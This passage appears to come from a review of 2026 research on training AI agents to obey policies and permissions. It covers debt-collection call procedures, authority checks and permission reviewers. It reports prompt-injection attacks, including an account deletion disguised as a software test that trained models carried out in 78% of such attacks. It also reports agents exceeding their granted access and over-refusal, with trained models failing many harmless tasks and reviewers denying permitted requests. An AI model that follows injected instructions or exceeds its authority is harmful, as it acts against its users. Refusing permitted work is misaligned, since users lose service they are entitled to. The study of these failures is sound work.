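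On τ-Bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, the original Qwen3-32B completed 27.0% of tasks with the policy in its prompt. The model trained on demonstrations alone completed 23.5%, and the model trained on both demonstrations and the policy material completed 28.7%. These are 31, 27 and 33 tasks out of 115, so the differences could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues measured task success, and an agent can fail a task by miscalculating as well as by breaking a rule. The experiments therefore show that policy training helps agents succeed more often without the policy document, but they don't show how often agents do something the policy forbids.

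### Voice agents with unfamiliar procedures

A developer can also keep the rules in the prompt and train the model to follow whatever rules appear there. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) applies this approach to Thai debt-collection calls. By law, a collector may not reveal the debt to anyone but the debtor, so the agent has to confirm who has answered before mentioning it. Each creditor adds its own steps and changes them over time.

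The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,506 conversations that followed 297 artificial procedures. Tool names and steps varied between procedures, so the model couldn't rely on memorising one. The agent spoke only by choosing from a list of approved sentences, which worked like an action mask for speech. The most demanding test used a procedure from a family left out of training. The prompt included the procedure both before and after training.

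| Measure on the unfamiliar procedure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required tools used | 45 of 63 | 60 of 63 |
| Correct outcome recorded | 11 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Declared constraints obeyed | 125 of 126 | 126 of 126 |
| Calls that passed every check | 8 of 21 | 18 of 21 |

The trained agent was much better at doing what the procedure required. It had almost no room to improve on the declared constraints, such as limits on how often it could ask for payment. Five of the 43 calls across all the tests also ruled out particular tools, and the agent never used them, even before training. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about omitted steps but little about forbidden actions.

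The model was trained to reproduce the agent's actions and was given the procedure only as input, so the study also didn't strictly test training to predict which actions are permitted. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues did not train a version without the procedure or on a single procedure, so we can't tell how much the variety of procedures contributed. Model size also mattered. The small model passed 15 of the 43 calls before training and 40 after it, while a model three times as large passed 37 without this training.

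The same specification produced the training data and the test, much as NAVSIM's formula did for driving. An audit found 11 defects in the specifications and the material derived from them, including three that the test could not detect. Another defect caused about 1% of the generated conversations to reveal a customer's balance to an unverified caller. An agent could copy such a mistake and still comply with its specification.

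### Permissions missing from the input

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training can't make agents respect permissions if the agents can't know what the user has permitted. They distinguish harmful text from harmful actions. Instructions for a crime are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them from the text. Deleting an account may be fine or a serious breach, depending on what the user has authorised.

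A is the authority the user has granted, and auth(a) is the authority that action a uses. The action breaks the rule when auth(a) exceeds A. If the input doesn't include A, two situations can look identical to the model but require different actions. Training can then teach the model only features that happen to correlate with whether an action is permitted, such as a word that often appears in attacks.

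Suppose the same request to delete an account is authorised 70% of the time, and the input doesn't show when. An agent that always complies will act without permission in 30% of cases, and one that always refuses will turn down the 70% that were authorised. More training examples can move the agent between these two results but can't remove both kinds of error.

Li and Zhao cite experiments with models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. One such model carried out harmful requests, including an account deletion presented as a software test, in 78% of attacks that lacked the usual warning signs. The trained models also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Models without this training also often exceeded their authority, and used only the access a task needed in fewer than 15% of requests.

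The account-deletion example supports the claim that training can teach superficial patterns. But it doesn't show that the input lacked the information needed to decide correctly, because the original model refused the same request. That model may have used the fact that the instruction came from retrieved material.

The objection also applies to some rules more than others. An email agent can recognise that blackmail is wrong without knowing what its user has authorised, so training on principles can work for that rule. It needs that information before it issues a refund or shares a private file. Li and Zhao conclude that a program outside the model should check every action against the authority granted, and that the agent should have no more access than its task requires.

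### Stating permissions in the input

If the problem is missing information, a developer can supply it. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put permission labels for the user, documents and tools into the model's input. They trained the model to write down, before it answers or acts, which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether to proceed. For example, if a question requires both sales and payroll access and the user has only sales access, the model should refuse.

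The training examples included users with the right permissions, the wrong ones or none. Li, Liu and colleagues report that almost no unauthorised attempts succeeded. For authorised users, the models chose the correct tool actions 95–96% of the time, about as often as after ordinary fine-tuning. But their accuracy on a test of general knowledge was 3 to 10 points lower. Some of that loss may be due to over-refusal.

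*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the central point more directly. In its scenarios, an agent asks to carry out an operation, such as a refund, and a second model reviews the request. Each operation appears in four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission. The operation is authorised in two of them and unauthorised in the others, perhaps because someone has withdrawn permission. A reviewer that judges by the operation alone will get half of the versions wrong.

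Two of the eight reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 test cases right. Models can therefore judge permission from text when the text contains the evidence, even without training on this test. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. That result supports Li and Zhao's view that judging content and judging authority are different tasks.

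A second test used 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of them correctly, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Requiring approval from both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard eliminated Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval, but also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B alone would have allowed.

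The number of operations blocked can also overstate how good a reviewer's judgement is. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with its decision, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers were unusable, and the system blocked all of those operations. Forcing the output into the correct format made all the decisions usable.

These were tests of reviewers, so they don't show that an agent would obey the permissions it had read. Baines and colleagues' clerks could quote a rule and then ignore it. Li and Zhao could also reply that an ordinary program can check any permission clear enough to write as a label. That is true of the labels in *Chain-of-Authorization*, where the program only has to compare two lists. But in the most detailed debt-collection procedure, software could check only 8 of the 35 constraints. The other 27 were ordinary sentences, and the agent's compliance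 with those depended on how well the model interpreted and followed them.
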